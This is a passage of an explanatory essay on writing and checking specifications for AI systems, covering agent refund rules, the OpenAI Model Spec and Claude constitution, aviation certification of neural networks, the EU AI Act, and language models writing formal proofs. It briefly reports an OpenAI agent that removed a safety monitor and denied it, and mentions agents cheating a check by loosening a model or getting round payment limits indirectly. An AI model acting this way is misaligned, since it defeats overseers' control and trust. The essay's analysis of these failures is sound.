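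The score on a finite set of cases is an estimate, so Alenezi defines a sound test by how rarely it accepts a system that falls short. Suppose the shop requires 95% correct decisions, has 200 test cases and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an agent that is below the target. The agent may then make at most four mistakes, so it must score at least 98%. If five mistakes were allowed, an agent just below the target would pass about 6% of the time.

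This rule protects customers but often fails good agents. An agent that is right 97% of the time exceeds the target, yet it would pass only about 28% of the time. The shop can improve those odds by testing the agent on more cases. It shouldn't rerun the test with slightly different prompts until one passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

Many outputs, such as the agent's explanations to customers, have no single right answer. For these, the shop could write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the rule that applies" and "promises nothing the shop doesn't offer". Teams often use a second language model to score answers against a rubric because human scoring is too slow. The second model becomes part of the specification, because a different model may apply "promises nothing" differently.

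Last year's cases also cover only what last year's customers tried. If none of them tried to talk the agent into an absurd deal, like the customer who got a car for $1, a score of 98% on those cases is no evidence that the agent would resist.

### Output schemas and rules for actions

An output schema fixes the fields and permitted values of a reply, as a data schema does for records. Suppliers can guarantee that a model's output follows a schema, often by blocking, at each step, any next piece of text that would break it. This resembles the constraint layers that cap a traffic light's second colour. Stoica and colleagues report that a growing number of language models support such formats, and that OpenAI offers them as a feature called structured outputs.

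A schema checks the form of a reply but very little of its meaning. The reply "refund, 80" is valid even if the customer has no right to a refund. Stoica and colleagues therefore call schemas a weak form of solution specification. Schemas are useful in practice because they let the next program in the chain read the reply.

The shop can also check an agent's actions. To move money, the agent has to call a function in the payment system, and a small program can inspect that call first and refuse it if necessary. A formula is relatively easy to write here, for the reason Jackson gave about keyboards: an order number and an amount are exact, unlike "entitled to it."

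Even so, the formula in the table has a hole. If a customer paid 80 for an order, the agent could refund 80 today and another 80 tomorrow, and each payment would satisfy the rule. The rule has to count earlier refunds:

□(refund(o, a) → refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o)).

The corrected rule still doesn't stop the agent from sending the customer a voucher. The shop would need another rule for vouchers, and one for every other way to give money away. OpenAI's general instructions to its models now include a sentence, in ordinary prose, that a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. That sentence covers vouchers and methods nobody has thought of, but no program can check compliance with it before a payment goes out.

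Neither version can establish whether the customer's parcel arrived broken. The agent has only the customer's word and perhaps a photograph, so the requirement that only entitled customers get refunds still depends on a domain assumption about customers' honesty. Some actions are also hard to undo. Stoica and colleagues propose that software record how to reverse each operation, which works for a changed file but not for an email that somebody has read.

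### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The companies that train language models write a different kind of specification, called a behaviour specification, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave across all tasks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec is formal in the sense of being official, but it is written in prose rather than in a language with exact syntax and meaning.

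An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with an overview meant mainly for people. The rest is instructions to the model, starting with definitions and a chain of command that determines which instructions prevail in a conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build applications direct the model within them, and users direct it within what the developers allow. Users can explicitly override some of the principles, and even a hint from the context can override the weakest ones, called guidelines. The refund shop's prompt is therefore subject to a hierarchy that OpenAI wrote.

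On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision added guidance on context, oversight and agency and removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes guidance of this kind in an earlier version, including a warm and empathetic default tone and a style section that covered bullet points and code snippets.

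The new structure changes less than it might seem to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions and the chain of command essentially unchanged. But users can now override one rule that only OpenAI could change before, the requirement to control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz also objects to what OpenAI counts as style. He would have given more weight to the old text's instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which OpenAI trimmed.

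Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. The company had earlier developed Constitutional AI, a training method that uses written principles to make harmful answers less likely. Mowshowitz describes the Claude constitution as a document about character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. He thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

The difference affects how testers can check compliance. They can often tell from one conversation whether a model revealed private data, but they need many conversations to judge whether it has good character, and they may disagree about what they saw. But a model that had learned good character might behave well in situations that no rule covers.

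Writing a behaviour specification in prose is becoming normal for companies that train the most capable models. In October 2025, researchers could still describe OpenAI's as the only detailed public one. Microsoft had published its own by September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In November 2026, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues wrote in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers from around the world had begun to publish such documents, but that little independent guidance existed on how to write one.

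### Testing the specification and the models

The principles in a long list can contradict each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by generating requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user needs a paragraph telling a board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs. A model can't both follow the user's instructions and give the board an honest picture.

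1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict.
2. They added versions in which the user clearly favours one side, which brought the total to over 410,000 after filtering.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value.
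4. For samples of 1,000 requests, three language models acted as judges and decided whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. The majority verdict counted, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

| Sample of requests | All five OpenAI models comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| The twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
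| The OpenAI models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. If five models answer a request very differently, a clear specification should permit at least one of the answers. When all five answers violate the specification, Zhang and colleagues suspect that its principles conflict and no answer would have passed. They report finding direct contradictions when they read such cases.

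Another possible explanation is that the five models, all trained by one company, share a fault unrelated to the specification's wording. The percentages are also weak evidence about everyday use, since the researchers designed every request to cause a conflict. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and were testing a competitor's document, though no other detailed specification was public.

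Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The measured failure rate can therefore change fivefold depending on how a tester combines the judges' opinions. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

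OpenAI has also tested its own models for adherence to the Model Spec.

| Model | Rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI concludes that compliance generally improves with each generation. But most of the improvement came with GPT-5, and the later Thinking model scored two points lower than the earlier one. If OpenAI's graders disagree anywhere near as often as those of Zhang and colleagues, a two-point difference means very little.

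OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin cites a recent example in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. No one needs to consult the judges to agree that this was wrong.

### Judgment where the rules run out

OpenAI is relying more on values because its models now do more consequential work, in situations their instructions don't cover. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in those situations. The revised text warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, which takes the decision away from that person. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it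 should not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

The prompt experiments offer some support for shorter instructions. The models that Yang and colleagues tested followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, and they guessed format requirements better than any other kind, so it seems sensible to cut detailed style guidance. OpenAI can also train a preferred style into the model instead of describing it, an option that application builders lack.

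But the change may cause problems for a builder who depends on that style. If the shop's customers are used to short answers with bullet points, and neither OpenAI's document nor the shop's prompt mentions that format, the next model may write long paragraphs without breaking any specification. The shop can protect itself by stating the format or testing for it.

The argument for judgment is much weaker for firm limits. Three judges who read "act with care" may reach three different verdicts, and a company that wants to show its model complied can then choose a favourable judge. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the examples in the new text have an obvious answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do when the values conflict, as they often will.

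Zhang and colleagues recommend more examples of hard cases and clearer definitions. Both would help, but neither would turn the document into a formal specification, and no one has proposed a formula for honesty that covers every conversation. Some limits on agents' actions could become formulas, though, because software can observe a payment, a deleted file or a stopped monitor. A developer can have a program block an agent from removing a monitor and still leave the wording of answers to the model's judgment.

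## Where regulators require written specifications

A company that makes avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, can't put its software on an airliner until an aviation authority has accepted written evidence that the software meets its requirements. The main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Aviation engineers were therefore already writing specifications when machine learning arrived, and they have had to work out which of their specification practices still make sense for a trained network.

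### Tracing every line of code to a requirement

*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes DO-178C as the primary document by which authorities approve software in commercial aircraft. The standard covers planning, requirements, coding, testing and verification. It grades software by assurance level, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Companies need more evidence for software at more critical levels.

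Much of that evidence is about traceability. Suppose a requirement reads "the software shall warn the pilot when less than 800 kg of fuel remains". A programmer writes a line that compares the fuel with 800, and a tester derives two tests from the requirement, one with 750 kg and one with 850 kg. An inspector can trace the requirement to the line and back. The tester then measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If the tests cover every requirement but some line has never run, a requirement or a test is missing, or somebody added code that no requirement calls for.

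Neither technique works well on a neural network. The program that runs the network is easy to trace because it is short and only does simple arithmetic, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight is there because of a particular requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Testers could reach full coverage with one picture of a runway and still know almost nothing about how the network would handle the next picture.

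The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In a presentation for RTCA, the organisation that publishes DO-178C, Neogi (2023) asked whether anyone can extract an actionable specification from a dataset. For the pedestrian detector, that would mean turning the unwritten specification in its pictures into a written one that engineers can check.

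The difficulty is much smaller for less critical software. At level D, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tracing from the code to detailed requirements. The company mainly has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, which it can do for a network in much the same way as for any other program.

### From requirements to a network on board

Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, and up the right side from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. In 2020, a project by EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W instead. The first V ends with a trained and tested model, and the second covers putting that model on the aircraft's computer. EASA's guidance and ED-324/ARP6983, a joint draft standard from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, both use this process.

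Suppose a company wants a network that finds the runway in camera pictures and marks its edges on the pilot's display. The details here are invented, but the process goes roughly like this.

1. The engineers describe how pilots will use the marker and assess what could happen if it is wrong. This ordinary safety assessment sets the assurance level.
2. They write requirements for the machine-learning component, which is the network together with the code that prepares its inputs and outputs. One might be that the marked edge is within 3 metres of the real one in 99% of pictures taken less than 2 km away.
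3. They define the operational design domain as a set of parameters, such as visibility, time of day and runway width. They connect these to the conditions in which the whole aircraft operates. If the aircraft may land at night and the network works only by day, somebody has to decide what the display shows at night.
4. They check that the requirements are correct and complete.
5. They write requirements for the data, such as how many airports it covers and how accurate the labels must be. They keep training and test data apart.
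6. They train the network and record which data, settings and software produced each version.
7. They test the trained network on independent data against each requirement.
8. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers with fewer digits, and show that the conversion has not made it worse. DO-178C applies to the resulting code as usual.
9. They test the component inside the complete system, against the requirements they started with.

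For the second step, EASA's March 2024 concept paper lists the minimum types of requirement: safety, information security, functional, operational, interface, and other qualities such as scalability. The operational requirements must cover how the component detects inputs from outside its domain and what data it records. For the seventh step, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks for a quantified bound on how well the model generalises to new inputs and evidence that it remains stable under small disturbances.

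This is close to the pyramid process from the manifesto, in which requirements come before data and affect every later step. EASA draws arrows from later steps back to earlier ones, since it expects a lot of iteration. In the manifesto, requirements would ideally be formulas, whereas a company can follow the W with numbered sentences and thresholds. EASA is exploring formal proofs about networks as one way to show compliance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers such proofs intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and proposes a statistical certificate instead. That limit is too low for some networks, given what solvers proved in the 2026 competition, but few companies could state a camera network's whole task as a formula anyway.

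The W-shaped process also changes what traceability means. An inspector can trace the version on the aircraft back to the pictures and training run that produced it. If the network mistakes a motorway for a runway, this record will help engineers look for the cause, perhaps a shortage of motorways in the training data. But it won't show which weights are responsible, and engineers can't correct the part of the network that implements one requirement without retraining the rest.

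### A standard that was due in June

The committee writing ED-324/ARP6983 was formed in 2019. In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, it reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and that it aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The standard was not published that month. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. This date may also slip, since a companion document on use cases has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

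The standard's first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. It will also go no higher than level C, so a company can't use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't yet agreed on what to require at those levels. EASA has the same limit for now, and it doesn't let a company claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

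The most demanding written process for machine learning excludes the most critical functions, where people would most want one. This exclusion does not mean the process has failed.

 

The rules for large airliners allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the calculation used for the pedestrian detector, showing this by testing alone would take some 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Makers of ordinary software can't run such a test either, so they rely on requirements, reviews and tracing instead. The committee has not agreed on an adequate substitute to use for networks.

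### The Recommended Cruise Level network

The best-documented American case is a small one from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, whose Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The usual algorithm for this takes a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

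Collins chose the function because it was modest. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took over a year.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the white paper with which Collins began. It covered three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
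- the datasets, how Collins collected and selected them, and how it trained the network
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, a list of the evidence that would satisfy the existing rules. They recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle questions its general rules don't answer. The method applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. The network's small size did not reduce the evidence required.

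This shows that a neural network can fit into the existing system, but Collins had three advantages that many companies won't have. Level D didn't require it to trace code to detailed requirements or measure structural coverage. A pilot acts on the network's output, so the network doesn't control the aircraft directly. And the older algorithm presumably gives a good answer for any flight, so Collins could use it as a specification and generate as many test cases as it liked, but nobody has such an algorithm for finding runways in pictures.

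The account also comes from interested parties, since one of its three authors works for Collins. An agreed method of compliance establishes how the company can earn approval, but it is not evidence that the network has performed well in service.

### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA has taken part in the work on ED-324/ARP6983 but is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how a company develops a model than on how good the deployed model is. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that it expects companies to write requirements for. Here they are, with invented example requirements for an altitude adviser.

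| Characteristic | What it measures | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | 99% of suggestions are within 500 feet of the algorithm's |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Outside the domain, the display shows no suggestion |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, the average error is below 300 feet |
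| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The limit on the average error holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the suggestion by at most 1,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid input values | The data covers every combination of weight, wind and temperature ranges |

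These requirements are measurable, and a programmer could turn most of them into executable checks. The sensitivity requirement resembles local robustness, so a solver might even prove that a small network meets it.

The list suits a function with a few numerical inputs much better than one with a camera. If an adviser has five inputs and the company divides each into ten ranges, it can cover all 100,000 combinations when an algorithm supplies the answers. Nobody can cover the combinations of a million pixels, so the company would have to define completeness by parameters such as visibility and runway width, and it could overlook one that matters. Precision is also limited because it compares the model with its data, so a model that faithfully reproduces wrong labels has excellent precision.

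The FAA's objection is still reasonable. A company can keep perfect records of a training process that produced a poor network, and passengers' safety depends on the network. But tests of the finished model can cover only a limited number of cases, and they can share faults with the training data, such as the use of children as controls in the Covid-19 datasets. Evidence about the data and the process can reveal those faults. For a level D adviser, measuring the model may well be enough. The higher a function's level, the less a company can establish by measurement, and the more it also needs evidence about the process.

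The two sides are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. EASA also requires metrics and independent tests, and the committee calls its draft performance-based. The FAA asked Collins about data and training.

The FAA has also sponsored research on a third approach. In Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a team from GE imagines a system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings take pictures, a network estimates the aircraft's distance and heading from the centre line, and the autopilot does the steering. The team assumes level A and argues for three "overarching properties":

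- Intent: the written behaviour is what people need.
- Correctness: the system behaves as written in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything the system does beyond that causes no unacceptable harm.

The first two are close to validation and verification. The third deals with behaviour that nobody asked for, a problem that coverage used to solve. The team wrote requirements at three levels, from the whole system down to its parts, and formalised some in SADL, a near-English language with exact syntax. This goes further towards formal specification than anything EASA or the draft standard requires. But the system is hypothetical, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

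### Europe's general rules and America's single cases

EASA is writing general rules first. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act, which applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law.

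On 3 June 2026 the agency followed it with a proposed third issue of its concept paper. The new text extends to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to systems that may operate without a person present. Comments on the November proposal closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

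EASA (2026), which is writing these rules, concedes that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements in the conventional way. It advises authorities to ask applicants early what the system is for, where its limits are and what it should not be used for. A company needs to be able to answer those questions in prose before it writes thresholds.

The FAA works from individual cases like the one from Collins. In its AI roadmap, dated to August 2024 by FAA (2024) slides, the agency favours using existing regulation and taking small steps. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, the agency had no draft aircraft-certification policy of any kind open for comment on 28 September 2026.

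Manufacturers sell to both markets and fear having to certify their products twice. The American industry association AIA wants each regulator to recognise the others' findings, and warns that regulators who move too quickly will produce rules that nobody can harmonise. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, say duplicated certification would probably keep machine learning off aircraft. This prediction comes from people who would bear the cost, but it explains why a joint standard matters to them even when it covers only levels C and D.

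### High-risk systems, cars and medical devices

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The bank from the fairness example would have to comply with these duties.

Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must prepare technical documentation on its purpose, design, data and tests. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must state its assumptions about what the data measures and represents. In terms of D, S ⊨ R, the law requires the provider to write down part of D. The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it.

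The Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold and doesn't specify which of the bank's three incompatible definitions of fairness to use. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, though authorities can ask to see the documentation later. Under the 2024 text, the requirements apply to these uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so a provider's deadline depends on that amendment.

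ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for the safety of AI in road vehicles, was published in December 2024. Engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues had earlier complained that their safety standards gave too little guidance on machine learning. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must write safety requirements for the AI component and requirements for its datasets, and must argue from evidence that the component is safe enough. The standard is voluntary unless a customer or an authority requires it. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own.

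Other regulators could usefully copy one feature of the American guidance on medical devices, which lets a company that expects to retrain its model submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and which results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release retrained versions that comply with it without submitting a new application. For instance, a maker of software that detects pneumonia might promise that any new version will find at least 92% of cases on a fixed set of scans, a figure it has to choose before it sees the new model's score.

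| Field | What the company writes | Usual degree of formality | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Requirements, operational design domain, data requirements, test evidence | Measurable requirements | The aviation authority, before approval |
| High-risk uses under the AI Act | Technical documentation, data assumptions, declared accuracy | Prose with some figures | Mostly the provider itself |
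| Road vehicles | Safety and data requirements, a safety argument | Prose and measurable requirements | An authority in Europe, the manufacturer in the US |
| Medical devices in the US | Intended use, test results and, if the company wants one, a change plan | Measurable requirements | The FDA, usually before sale |

These regimes generally don't require a logical formula for what a model must do. A company may offer a proof as evidence, and in aviation, a supplement to DO-178C already lets companies replace some tests of ordinary software with proofs.

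### Whether the habit spreads

Aviation's history is a reason to doubt that formal specifications will spread beyond regulated fields. The first version of DO-178, aviation's software standard, came out in 1982, yet decades later surveys of ordinary software development still found requirements written as free-form text lists, with little formal notation. Companies outside aviation could have copied the standard, but most didn't because they had no regulator to satisfy and no accident to fear.

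Regulated fields borrow ideas from one another. Aviation took the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, and the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 drew on a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) hoped other industries could use aviation's process. They compared existing standards with a draft list of aviation's objectives, and only three standards covered more than half of the list. Since aviation engineers drew up the list, low coverage may partly reflect different needs in other industries.

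The AI Act could have a wider effect because it applies to banks and employers as well as engineering companies. A bank that buys a model will need its supplier's description of the data, and a supplier that has written one for a regulated customer can easily give it to its other customers. The Act could plausibly spread documentation and declared metrics this way, but these fall far short of formal specifications.

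Whether the documents improve anything depends largely on when people write them. The Act requires the documentation before the product goes on sale, but a team can still train a model first and then declare whatever accuracy it reached appropriate. This is harder when an aviation authority has agreed on the evidence in advance or an FDA reviewer has a signed plan. None of the regulators has published a comparison of models built under such rules with similar models built without them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

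Strict regulation can also lead companies to use less machine learning. EASA has noticed that aviation's safety standards push some applicants back towards AI built from explicit rules and knowledge. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Its engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand said the company chose these functions because learned models perform best where the aircraft has to recognise what it sees. Correct answers are also hardest to specify for these functions.

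## AI systems that write specifications and proofs

Few software companies can justify an effort like the 20 person-years spent on seL4. Language models can now write both specifications and proofs, so formal methods may become practical for teams that have no regulator to satisfy. So far, however, the work of proving a property has shrunk much more than the work of deciding which property to prove.

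### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source libraries by fuzzing. A fuzz test feeds a huge number of generated inputs, many of them malformed, to one entry point of a library and checks for crashes. The test's author doesn't have to work out the right output for each input, because no input should crash the program.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned fuzz tests into proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million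 digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in a few weeks, about 750,000 lines per test program (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker Rocq rejects any invalid step. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs rely on the domain assumptions that each test program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a version of Linux that behaves like the mathematical model. They don't apply to the same library compiled for a laptop, which is a different program. They also cover only what the test programs do with the library, so bugs may remain elsewhere in it.

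Comparing the project's few weeks with the effort behind seL4 is misleading, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification demands. An image library that decoded every picture upside down could still satisfy the no-crash property. That property is a partial specification that makes sense for almost any program, and the fuzz tests already contained the entry points and assertions. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can produce proofs with little effort, but weak evidence about how much effort a new specification takes to write.

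Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, deals with logic bugs, which proofs that a program won't crash don't cover. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment system can refund the same order twice without crashing. To prove that it never does this, someone must first write down the rule against it.

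### Specifications inferred from existing systems

In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work out the specifications on their own. Their software checks systems in which many computers or threads act at once, such as distributed databases. Bugs in these systems may appear only when events happen in a rare order, so ordinary tests tend to miss them. Some of these researchers had earlier spent months writing such specifications by hand.

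1. The agents read a system's code, comments, documentation and bug reports, and infer invariants, which are properties that must always hold.
2. They write a simplified model of the system in the language TLA+, leaving out details that don't affect the invariants.
3. They run the real system, record what it does and check that the model allows the same events.
4. A model checker searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks an invariant.
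5. The agents try to force the real system through the same sequence and save the result as a test.

An agent could cheat at the third step by loosening the model until it allows everything. For example, a model in which any computer may vote for any candidate will match every recorded election. The fourth step usually exposes this, because a model that allows too much breaks invariants that the real system obeys.

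Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. One bug, present since 2021, could freeze programs that use a library supplied with the GCC compiler. The median check took 3.69 hours and cost $57. That low price depends on both a capable model and the elaborate process around it. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, while the model found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62, and with Haiku 4.5 it found none.

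Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because they reproduced the bugs in the real code. Reproducing the bugs proves that the systems break the invariants, but developers still have to decide whether they wanted those invariants. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 reported bugs. The process also still requires human work, since confirming two bugs in the GCC library took a person an hour and a half.

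The agents often got invariants wrong at first and had to revise them for 36 of the 48 systems. In software for network switches, they assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as the moment when one gateway takes over from the other, and the agents needed four revisions to get the invariant right.

The agents did better with MongoDB, a database that stores copies of its data on several computers. Under the textbook rule, an entry counts as committed only once most of the computers have saved it permanently. MongoDB's developers deliberately allow a faster setting in which holding the entry in memory is enough. The agents found this decision in the project's history and adopted the weaker rule.

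This was sensible, because the developers knew what they were giving up. But about 87% of the invariants across all systems cite code or comments as evidence, and only 20% cite documentation or reference literature. If developers misunderstand what users need and consistently build that mistake into the code, an agent that learns the rules from the code may make the same mistake.

### A sorting function that returns an empty list

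Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list, and the agent specifies only that the result must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The agent can prove this in a line or two. Adding conditions helps but may not be enough. The table shows what a function could return for the list [3, 1, 3].

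| Specification | A result that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | [] |
| In order, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing the same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, and each value appears as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

Only the last specification describes sorting. Most programmers would notice the problem with the first, though the third might fool some. In a payment system with 200 rules, a missing condition is much harder to see.

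An assumption that is never true can also make a proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example from the FaithformBench study, in which researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) When the system translated the statement into the language Lean, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

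### Wrong programs that pass

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often specifications written by language models match what people asked for. They collected 1,403 solutions in C to 500 programming-contest problems. Of these solutions, 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. They gave three models a problem's description and one of its solutions, without saying whether the solution was correct, and had each model write a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the solution met the specification.

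A faithful specification should reject a wrong program. Wang and colleagues used test cases to check whether each specification accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones.

| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 24% |

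Few programs passed, whether correct or wrong, and a pass is far from a guarantee that a program is correct. More than half of the programs that passed with GPT-5.4-mini were wrong, as were about one in five with GPT-5.5. These shares would be lower if the collection had not contained nearly twice as many wrong programs as correct ones.

Some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak, like the specification that accepts an empty list. More often, the model had read the faulty program and described what it does instead of what the problem required. For instance, if a program that should add up a list skips the last number, a specification that also skips it will let the program pass.

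One of the problems is to find the number of cells in a shape that grows in steps. When GPT-5.5 was given only a correct program, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. The verifier would also have accepted a wrong formula copied from a wrong program. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem's description, it specified how the shape grows from one step to the next. This was closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A developer who chose between the two specifications by whether the verifier accepted them would choose the less informative one.

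Letting the models revise their work after seeing the verifier's response raised the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5's results improved after the first revision and then got worse, perhaps because some later changes made the specification match the faulty program more closely.

The study probably underestimates what current models can do. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and the test cases couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 of its specifications correct, but the automatic method recognised only seven. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, reports that Claude Code, working as an agent, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a different set of problems, although a stricter scoring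 method accepted 81.3%.

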